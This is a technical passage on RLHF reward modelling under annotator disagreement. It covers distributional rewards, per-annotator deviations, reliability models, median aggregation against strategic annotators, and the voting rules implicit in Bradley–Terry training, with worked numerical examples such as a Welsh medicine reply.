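Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for using language models in place of varied annotators is mixed. Ten answers from one model vary because of random sampling, not because of the different preferences that make people disagree. The sampling method can also hide the model's uncertainty. The researchers sampled only from the most likely options that together make up 90% of the probability. If the model answers with a single token and gives one response a probability of 0.92, the other response can never receive a vote.

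*Diverging Preferences* found that language models used as judges consistently pick a winner even where people disagree. *AlpacaFarm*, described in the previous section, had to flip labels at random to make its simulated annotators vary as much as people do.

Synthetic judgements can still be good value for training. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), synthetic preference data reached high win rates cheaply. Human data took more than ten times the budget to match them on helpfulness, and did not match them on summarisation. But the gains from adding synthetic data levelled off early, and mixing the two kinds of data did not combine their strengths. Win rates measure overall quality, so they cannot show whether synthetic votes split on the same comparisons as human votes.

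### Predicting a spread of rewards

A single reward cannot distinguish indifference from polarisation. If people split evenly on a pair, the Bradley–Terry margin is zero whether the responses are nearly identical or half the population loves one and half loves the other. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, therefore train the reward model to predict a distribution of rewards for each response. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

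P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The other version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced reward values.

They tested this on HH, where annotators judged some pairs by how helpful the responses were and others by how harmless. Merging the two sets hides which criterion each annotator used. They measured r², the share of the variation in rewards that comes from differences between responses rather than spread within each response's distribution. In the version that uses normal distributions, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. It was only 0.53 for the merged data, which revealed the conflict between the two criteria even though they weren't labelled.

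They then used the spread to make the reward more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the merged data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted reward distribution reduced this to 20% in the normal version and 13% in the version with separate reward values. Accuracy on helpfulness was about two points lower than the ordinary model's. Without this adjustment, both versions preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did.

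Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method represents disagreement, not uncertainty from limited data. The model could learn the conflict between HH's two criteria because tens of thousands of comparisons reflected each one, but a single comparison shows no such conflict. If a rhyming response wins its only comparison, the model can make that result more probable by raising the mean of the response's predicted score or narrowing its spread, and so end up predicting a high score with little uncertainty.

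Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the scale of the spread is also arbitrary, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. They fix the scale with extra labels that record whether a response exceeds each of two quality thresholds, one low and one high. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds them with probabilities 0.84 and 0.50, its mean is one standard deviation above the low threshold and equal to the high one. The mean is therefore 1 and the standard deviation is 2.

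Fang and colleagues report better reward models and policies on four datasets with split votes. But their threshold labels came from existing reward models or language-model judges, so the estimated spread may partly reflect the biases of one automatic scorer.

### A shared reward with personal deviations

If the dataset records who made each comparison, the developer can model taste directly. Let h be a response's features, and suppose annotator i scores it as

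⟨w + u_i, h⟩.

All annotators share the weights w, and u_i is annotator i's deviation from them. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on all comparisons plus a penalty of (λ/2) × ‖u_i‖² for each annotator. The developer then trains the policy using the reward given by w alone.

If w has no penalty of its own, it ends up as the plain average of the annotators' personal weights. Changing w shifts everyone's reward together, so at the minimum the slopes of all the annotators' losses must sum to zero. Each annotator's slope also equals −λu_i, so the deviations u_i sum to zero too. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that when rewards are weighted sums of features, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the rewards.

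In a small example, responses differ only in length. One prolific annotator makes 100 comparisons and picks the shorter response in 90. Nine others make ten comparisons each, and each picks the shorter response in five of their ten. An ordinary reward model pools the data, in which the shorter response wins 135 of 190 comparisons, and learns a weight of 0.90 on brevity. A model with personal deviations and λ = 1 learns a shared weight of only 0.27 and a deviation of 1.75 for the prolific annotator. Using the shared weight alone, the predicted chance that a shorter response wins falls from 71% to 57%.

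The separation works here because other people also judged length. The next table returns to rhymes, which appear only in the comparisons listed and always win. The fit uses a squared penalty of 0.1 on both the shared weight and the deviations.

| Who preferred the rhyme | Weight decay alone | Shared weight when the model includes deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One person, once | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| One person, 100 times | 5.2 | 2.9 |
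| 100 people, once each | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Modelling the annotator lets the reward model treat a hundred choices by one person differently from one choice each by a hundred people, which weight decay alone cannot do. It helps less after a single choice, which gives no evidence about whether the preference is personal, so the model splits the preference equally between the shared weight w and the annotator's deviation u_i. If w had no penalty, u_i would absorb none of the preference and w would grow without limit.

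The method therefore needs annotator identifiers, several comparisons per person, and different people judging the same pairs or at least the same features. HH has no identifiers, while PRISM has them but its median annotator made only 19 comparisons, so few that random variation in a person's choices could be mistaken for a real preference.

Collecting more anonymous comparisons cannot substitute for knowing who gave them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, no method can always rank options correctly by their average reward across people. If 70% of people slightly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B, the records look the same as if everyone's preferences were mild. Repeated choices by the same person can reveal how strong a preference is, if people choose less consistently when they care less.

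#### Low-rank models

Giving each of 115 annotators a personal deviation from the shared weight on each of 4,096 features takes about 471,000 numbers. Low-rank models instead describe each annotator's taste as a mixture of a few patterns. With five patterns, the model needs about 21,000 numbers, only five of which are specific to each annotator. This makes it harder for the model to memorise individual comparisons, but a taste that doesn't fit any of the patterns can still affect the shared weights.

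Researchers usually judge personalised models by how well they predict each individual, which is a different goal from improving the shared reward. Eldagla and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, comes closest to testing the shared reward. But they measured the gain on held-out annotators against a reward model that had not been adapted to the dataset, so some or all of it could come from the extra data. To isolate the benefit of the deviations, researchers would need to fit a pooled model to the same comparisons and test both models on held-out annotators.

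### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Chen and colleagues' method, Crowd-BT, models how often each annotator is right instead of what they like. Annotator k reports the true preference with probability η_k, so the probability that they pick A is

η_k × σ(d) + (1 − η_k) × σ(−d).

An annotator with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model. One with η = 0.5 picks at random, so their comparisons have no effect on the scores. If η is near 0, Crowd-BT reverses the annotator's choices. Setting η to 0.95 for everyone gives the random-answer model described earlier, so Crowd-BT is that model with a separate error rate for each person.

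The method alternates between estimating the scores with the annotators' reliabilities fixed and estimating the reliabilities with the scores fixed. It starts by assuming that every annotator is reliable. This works if most of them are, but if most are usually wrong, the method can settle on the reverse order. In a simulation where annotators were right only a third of the time on average, accuracy was 11% from this starting point, and 90% when the researchers first estimated each annotator's reliability from five pairs with known answers.

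Like the random-answer model, Crowd-BT lets the margin keep growing after a lone win, so Chen and colleagues compare every item with an imaginary one. Each item gets one win and one loss against it, each weighted by λ. At λ = 0.5, a lone win by a fully reliable annotator produces a margin of 1.5, and a hundred unanimous wins produce 5.4.

In their test on real data, 624 people judged which of two texts was harder to read. With the best penalty strength for each method, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the correct order, compared with 68.2% for the Bradley–Terry model on individual votes and 67.0% for the same model on majority votes. Using majority votes did worst, probably because it discards the difference between narrow and unanimous votes.

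Reading difficulty has a reference answer, in this case a school grade from 1 to 12, but the tone of a chatbot's reply has none. Crowd-BT would give a low reliability to someone who carefully and consistently preferred blunt replies when most people preferred warm ones. Whether a minority taste should be rated as unreliable is a separate question.

### Limiting the influence of one person

Chen and colleagues also allowed each annotator at most 40 judgements, so that a few prolific people would not dominate. Such a limit is easy to set before collecting data, but imposing it afterwards can discard much of the data. Applied to HH, it would keep at most 4,600 of 169,352 comparisons.

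Weighting is less wasteful. In the earlier example about length, the developer could multiply the loss on each of the prolific annotator's comparisons by 0.1, so that all ten people count equally. The weight on brevity then falls from 0.90 to 0.16 without any personal deviations. This needs only annotator identifiers, but it reduces the influence of the prolific annotator's accurate judgements too. Weighting alone also cannot prevent an infinite reward, because multiplying the loss on a lone win by 0.1 makes the margin grow more slowly but does not limit it.

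Developers can use held-out annotators both to check whether a reward model has learned one person's taste and to tune its training. They put all of each annotator's comparisons in either the training set or the validation set, then use the validation loss to choose the penalty strength and decide when to stop training.

If several people judged each pair, the split must also keep all judgements of a pair on the same side. Holding out 20% of annotators and 20% of pairs leaves, on average, 64% of the judgements for training and 4% for validation, with the other 32% in neither set. The validation set also needs enough annotators. A tenth of HH's annotators is 11 or 12 people, so if accuracy varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

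### Taking the median of annotators' rewards

A stronger safeguard is to fit a separate reward for each person and take the median. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) designed such a method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, for annotators who lie about their preferences to influence the policy. To show why someone might lie, they give an example in which annotator 1 cares only about one feature and annotator 2 only about another. Response A has ½ of each feature, while response B has ¾ of the first and none of the second.

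If both annotators are honest, A's total reward is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the policy produces A. But annotator 1 can claim to dislike the second feature as strongly as they like the first. This lowers A's total to 0.5 and leaves B's at 0.75, so the policy produces B, which annotator 1 prefers.

The method has three steps:

1. Find each annotator's maximum likelihood weights, along with a range of other weights that fit that person's comparisons nearly as well.
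2. Take the median across annotators separately for each feature, for every combination of weights within those ranges.
3. Choose the policy with the best result under the least favourable of these medians.

The median also protects against honest but extreme estimates. If five annotators' weights on rhyming are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 50, the mean is about 10, but the median is 0.1 and would stay there however large the biggest weight was.

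Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that an annotator's gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. HH averages about 1,470 comparisons per annotator, so this factor is 0.08 for ten features and 1.7 for 4,096. These figures leave out constants and a further factor for how well the comparisons cover possible policies. Their bound on the policy's loss of quality contains √(d/n) multiplied by the number of annotators. For HH's 115 annotators and ten features, that term is about 9, which is too large to guarantee anything useful if rewards are around 1.

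The proof also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that a policy can change the average of each feature independently. The second assumption may not hold in practice, since features such as length and the number of lists tend to rise together. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because the researchers also prove that, in the worst case, a method that completely removes the incentive to lie achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of annotators.

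With real preference data, most annotators will never have judged a rhyming response, so the developer can't estimate their weight on rhyming from their comparisons. If the developer sets those missing weights to zero, the median weight will also be zero. That removes one person's mistaken enthusiasm for rhymes, but it would also remove a preference shared by every annotator who had judged a rhyming response.

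## Telling an annotator's error from a minority preference

Setting a missing weight to zero treats a preference as absent because few people had the chance to express it. Other forms of regularisation often have a milder version of this effect, reducing a preference's influence when fewer comparisons support it. That works well if rare preferences are mostly mistakes, but a lone annotator may be the only expert in the pool or may represent a group that the developer barely sampled.

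### One judgement in Welsh

Suppose a dataset contains a single comparison of two replies in Welsh to a question about a medicine. A is formal, B is chatty, and the annotator picked A. Perhaps the annotator was careless and people would split evenly, in which case the right reward margin is 0. Perhaps the annotator noticed that B mistranslates the dose, and 95% of people who could spot the error would also pick A, which implies a margin of 2.9. Or perhaps 80% of Welsh speakers like formal replies, which implies 1.4.

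With the squared penalty described earlier, at λ = 0.36, the reward model learns a margin of 1.2 in each case. That margin is too high for the careless choice, far too low for the expert's and about right for the shared taste. Adjusting λ cannot fix this, because the record is identical in all three cases.

Sharing features with other languages can weaken the learned Welsh preference further, because the penalty then pulls it towards the English preference instead of towards indifference. Suppose English speakers preferred the chatty reply in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, so the model has learned a margin of 1.0 in favour of chatty replies. If the model also has a separate adjustment for Welsh, with the same penalty strength, the lone Welsh comparison produces a margin of only 0.2 in favour of the formal reply.

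Dai and Fleisig point out that RLHF annotators do not always represent the general population, and that nothing guarantees which of them judge which responses. The annotator who compared responses to the Welsh prompt might have been a pharmacist from Bangor or someone relying on translation software, and the published record may not show which.

### The voting rule inside Bradley–Terry training

Removing the penalty would not make the reward model neutral between majorities and minorities. Even with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training turns conflicting choices into one ranking. Under ideal conditions, that ranking follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each response by the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative.

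Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for a single prompt. They assume that every response has its own free score, that the data reveal exactly what share of people prefer each response to each other one, and that the best rewards are finite. Let P(y, z) be the share who prefer y to z. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward r(y) is proportional to

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)].

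At the minimum this slope is zero, so

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the consequences with five people ranking three colours. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. If everyone compares every pair, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two. Red gets the highest reward, although three of the five people prefer blue to both alternatives. Solving the equation above gives red a reward about 0.3 higher than blue's, so a policy with β = 5 chooses red 4.6 times as often as blue if the two start out equally likely.

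Blue loses because the minority ranks it last. The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable, so here it gives the minority more influence than a majority vote would. Halpern and colleagues also report the classic criticism that the Borda count can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The result also depends on which comparisons are in the dataset. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this dependence as a key limitation of RLHF. If red and blue appear equally often but green appears less than half as often as either, blue comes out ahead, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

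A squared penalty, counted once per response, changes the equation to

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) + c(y) × r(y),

where c(y) is the penalty strength divided by how often y appears in comparisons. If all responses appear equally often, the right-hand side is still the same rising function of r(y) for each, so the penalty shrinks the margins and leaves the ranking alone. If one response appears a tenth as often as the others, its c(y) is ten times as large. A rare response that people like can then fall behind a common one that they like less. The objection that regularisation penalises rarity is therefore correct when the data are uneven, as they nearly always are in RLHF.

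### Taking majority votes first

Developers who collect several votes on a pair often keep only the majority's choice. This replaces every P(y, z) with 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score becomes the share of alternatives it beats by majority vote. Ranking responses by that share is a different voting rule, the Copeland rule. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it now comes first, and the minority's low opinion of it no longer lowers its score.

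Blue is a Condorcet winner: a majority prefers it to each alternative in a one-on-one comparison. If the labels record only the majority's choice, Blue wins every comparison it is in, so its reward is infinite unless the developer adds a penalty.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the same idea to explain why RLHF performs well despite failing standard tests from voting theory. They assume that at most one annotator judges each pair, so every label is already 0 or 1. They show that the reward model then gives the highest reward to the Condorcet winner, if one exists, and reproduces the ranking implied by the pairwise majorities whenever those majorities are consistent with one another. For pairs with several judgements, they recommend taking a majority vote before training.

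However, each of these majorities consists of one person. If a different random annotator judges each pair of colours, blue wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. The result shows that the reward model agrees with the recorded choices, which may differ from what most people want. The link to the Copeland rule also holds only if every pair of responses is compared, whereas in typical RLHF data each response is compared with only one other. If an unusual response won its only comparison, a reward model that follows the majority reproduces one annotator's choice.

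### What one comparison per person conceals

An even split of votes can mean that everyone is indifferent between responses A and B, or that half the population strongly prefers A and the other half strongly prefers B. If each person makes only one comparison, we can't tell these two cases apart, however much data we collect.

The distinction between an annotator's error and a minority preference matters to a developer who wants to avoid responses that many users dislike. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the first response.

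A second comparison from each person can separate the two populations. If everyone judges the same pair twice, indifferent people give matching answers half of the time, while people with firm preferences always do. More generally, let V be the variance between people in their chance of picking A. Then

(how often one person's two answers match) − (how often two people's answers match) = 2V.

If people agree with their own earlier choice 80% of the time and with each other 60% of the time, V is 0.1, so the chance of picking A has a standard deviation of 0.32 across people. The formula assumes that each person's two answers are independent, so someone who remembers and repeats their first answer will appear to have a stable preference.

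Halpern and colleagues report that when rewards are weighted sums of features, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes in a population, under mild structural conditions. Other studies they cite get similar information by asking people to pick the best of three responses, or use decision times as a clue to how strongly people feel. These methods all describe a population, so they cannot show whether a particular choice was a lapse.

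#### The cost to average utility

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much the missing information can cost. In their model, each person gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers A to B with probability σ(γ × (utility of A − utility of B)). A larger γ means more consistent choices. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers. With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

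(γ/2) × (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ)),

even from unlimited comparisons. At γ = 5 this is about 2.5, so the best possible guarantee is about 39% of the achievable utility.

The proof relies on a minority preference that leaves the votes evenly split. Suppose γ = 5, and 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority almost always picks the special response and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so the special response wins about half of its comparisons. People are indifferent between the other responses, so those comparisons also split evenly. The votes therefore don't distinguish the special response from the others, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

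Standard RLHF can do worse than this. Without a limit on how far the policy may move, its worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to γ and at most in proportion to γ². With such a limit, the worst case grows exponentially. The exponential result relies on annotators comparing responses that the starting policy rarely produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared responses follow the starting policy's own distribution.

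They find that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It trains a policy whose responses people prefer, on average, at least half the time against those of any rival policy, without converting preferences into rewards. But it still has to estimate how many people prefer each response, and one annotator's choice is a poor estimate of that.

These are worst cases, and they assume that utilities are comparable between people.

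### When a reward model overrules everyone

In the earlier example about length, a reward computed from features reversed a preference that everyone shared. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves the theorem behind that example and shows that such a reversal can happen even if each annotator's own preferences fit a weighted sum of features perfectly.

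Their construction starts with three responses whose two features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose 70% of annotators value both features equally and rank the responses in that order. The other 30% dislike the first feature, ignore the second and rank the responses in reverse. The best fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.58 and the second a weight of zero.

If we add a near-copy of each response, this fit stays almost unchanged. Suppose the copy of (0, 0) is at (−0.01, 0.03). Both groups prefer this copy to the original, the larger group because it has more of the second feature and the smaller group because it has less of the first. But the reward model, which gives almost no weight to the second feature, ranks the copy below the original.

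*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that a limit on the weights can make a reward model reverse a comparison even when there is only one annotator, who never makes a mistake. Suppose this annotator values the first feature at 0.5 and the second at 1, and compares responses at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator ranks the first response highest and the third above the second. If the weight vector must have length 1, the reward model puts the second above the third, because fitting the comparisons with the first response reduces the loss much more and so takes up nearly all of the limited weight.

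Weight decay causes the same error in this example at λ = 0.1 but not at λ = 0.01, so strong regularisation can erase a preference that is clear to the annotator but corresponds to only a small difference in the model's features.

#### Repairs

More flexible reward models do not guarantee a solution. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a reward model can still contradict a preference all annotators share when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. The same is true of neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters.

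Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It always respects unanimous preferences, and it follows pairwise majorities when they form a ranking that a weighted sum of features can express. The rule ranks a given set of responses instead of minimising a loss, so it would be harder to fit into the usual training process.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that the learned reward preserves unanimous preferences under idealised conditions. The feature differences between compared responses must all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, and at least two annotators must have different tastes. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering every direction equally may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new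 ones. A feature that matters mainly in Welsh would probably need many more comparisons.

Under the same conditions, the model can still overrule a majority. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether this is a defect. If two groups want different things, a rule that always follows the majority switches completely from one group's preference to the other's when their shares cross 50%, whereas a developer may prefer a compromise.

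Better features cannot remove every conflict either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the part of a reward model's loss that looks avoidable into information that its features discard and disagreement that no single score can represent. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, as can happen when three equal groups rank the responses differently. Features that treat A and C as identical hide this cycle. Richer features reveal it, but no set of rewards can match all three majorities.

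In the experiments, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Limited data or imperfect training may explain this, because a perfectly fitted model could give no weight to features that did not help.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

Treating disagreement as noise makes most sense when there is a common standard, as when annotators judge whether reply B gives the wrong dose. If each annotator is independently right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right more often than any one of them. Some disagreement also comes from unclear instructions or chance. When most choices made by only one annotator are mistakes, softening the labels for those choices should improve the reward model.

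If 30% of people consistently prefer formal replies, a majority vote will usually overrule them, and adding more votes makes that result more predictable but not more correct. Ge and colleagues argue that people can legitimately disagree about how AI systems should behave because they have different values or priorities. On that view, averaging is a decision about whose preferences count, and calling the minority's choices noise hides that decision.

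Each view can be right about different comparisons in the same dataset. A developer can investigate a particular choice by asking the same annotator again and asking other people who can judge the responses. The table shows how this applies to the Welsh example.

| Why the annotator picked A | Same annotator, asked again | Other Welsh speakers | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Picks A about half the time | Split evenly | Soften or remove the label |
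| Noticed the wrong dose | Picks A again | Pick A once they know about the error | Keep the label and look for similar errors |
| Taste common among Welsh speakers | Usually picks A again | Mostly pick A | Learn a separate preference for Welsh prompts |
| Personal taste | Usually picks A again | Show no shared preference for A | Attribute the preference to the annotator |

A handful of extra judgements may not be enough to tell an error from a minority preference. If 80% of Welsh speakers prefer A, at least four of five randomly chosen speakers will pick it 74% of the time. If Welsh speakers are evenly divided, the same result will still occur 19% of the time.

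Stability alone is not enough reason to let a preference influence the policy. An annotator may consistently reward flattery or prefer confident answers to accurate ones. A reward model with both shared and annotator-specific weights can help estimate which annotators hold such a preference, but the developer still has to decide whether to follow it.

Expert judgements are the hardest to recognise from votes, because several other annotators can miss the error that the expert caught. Asking the annotator for a reason may help more than asking for another vote. If the annotator writes that reply B gives the wrong dose, the developer can check the dose.
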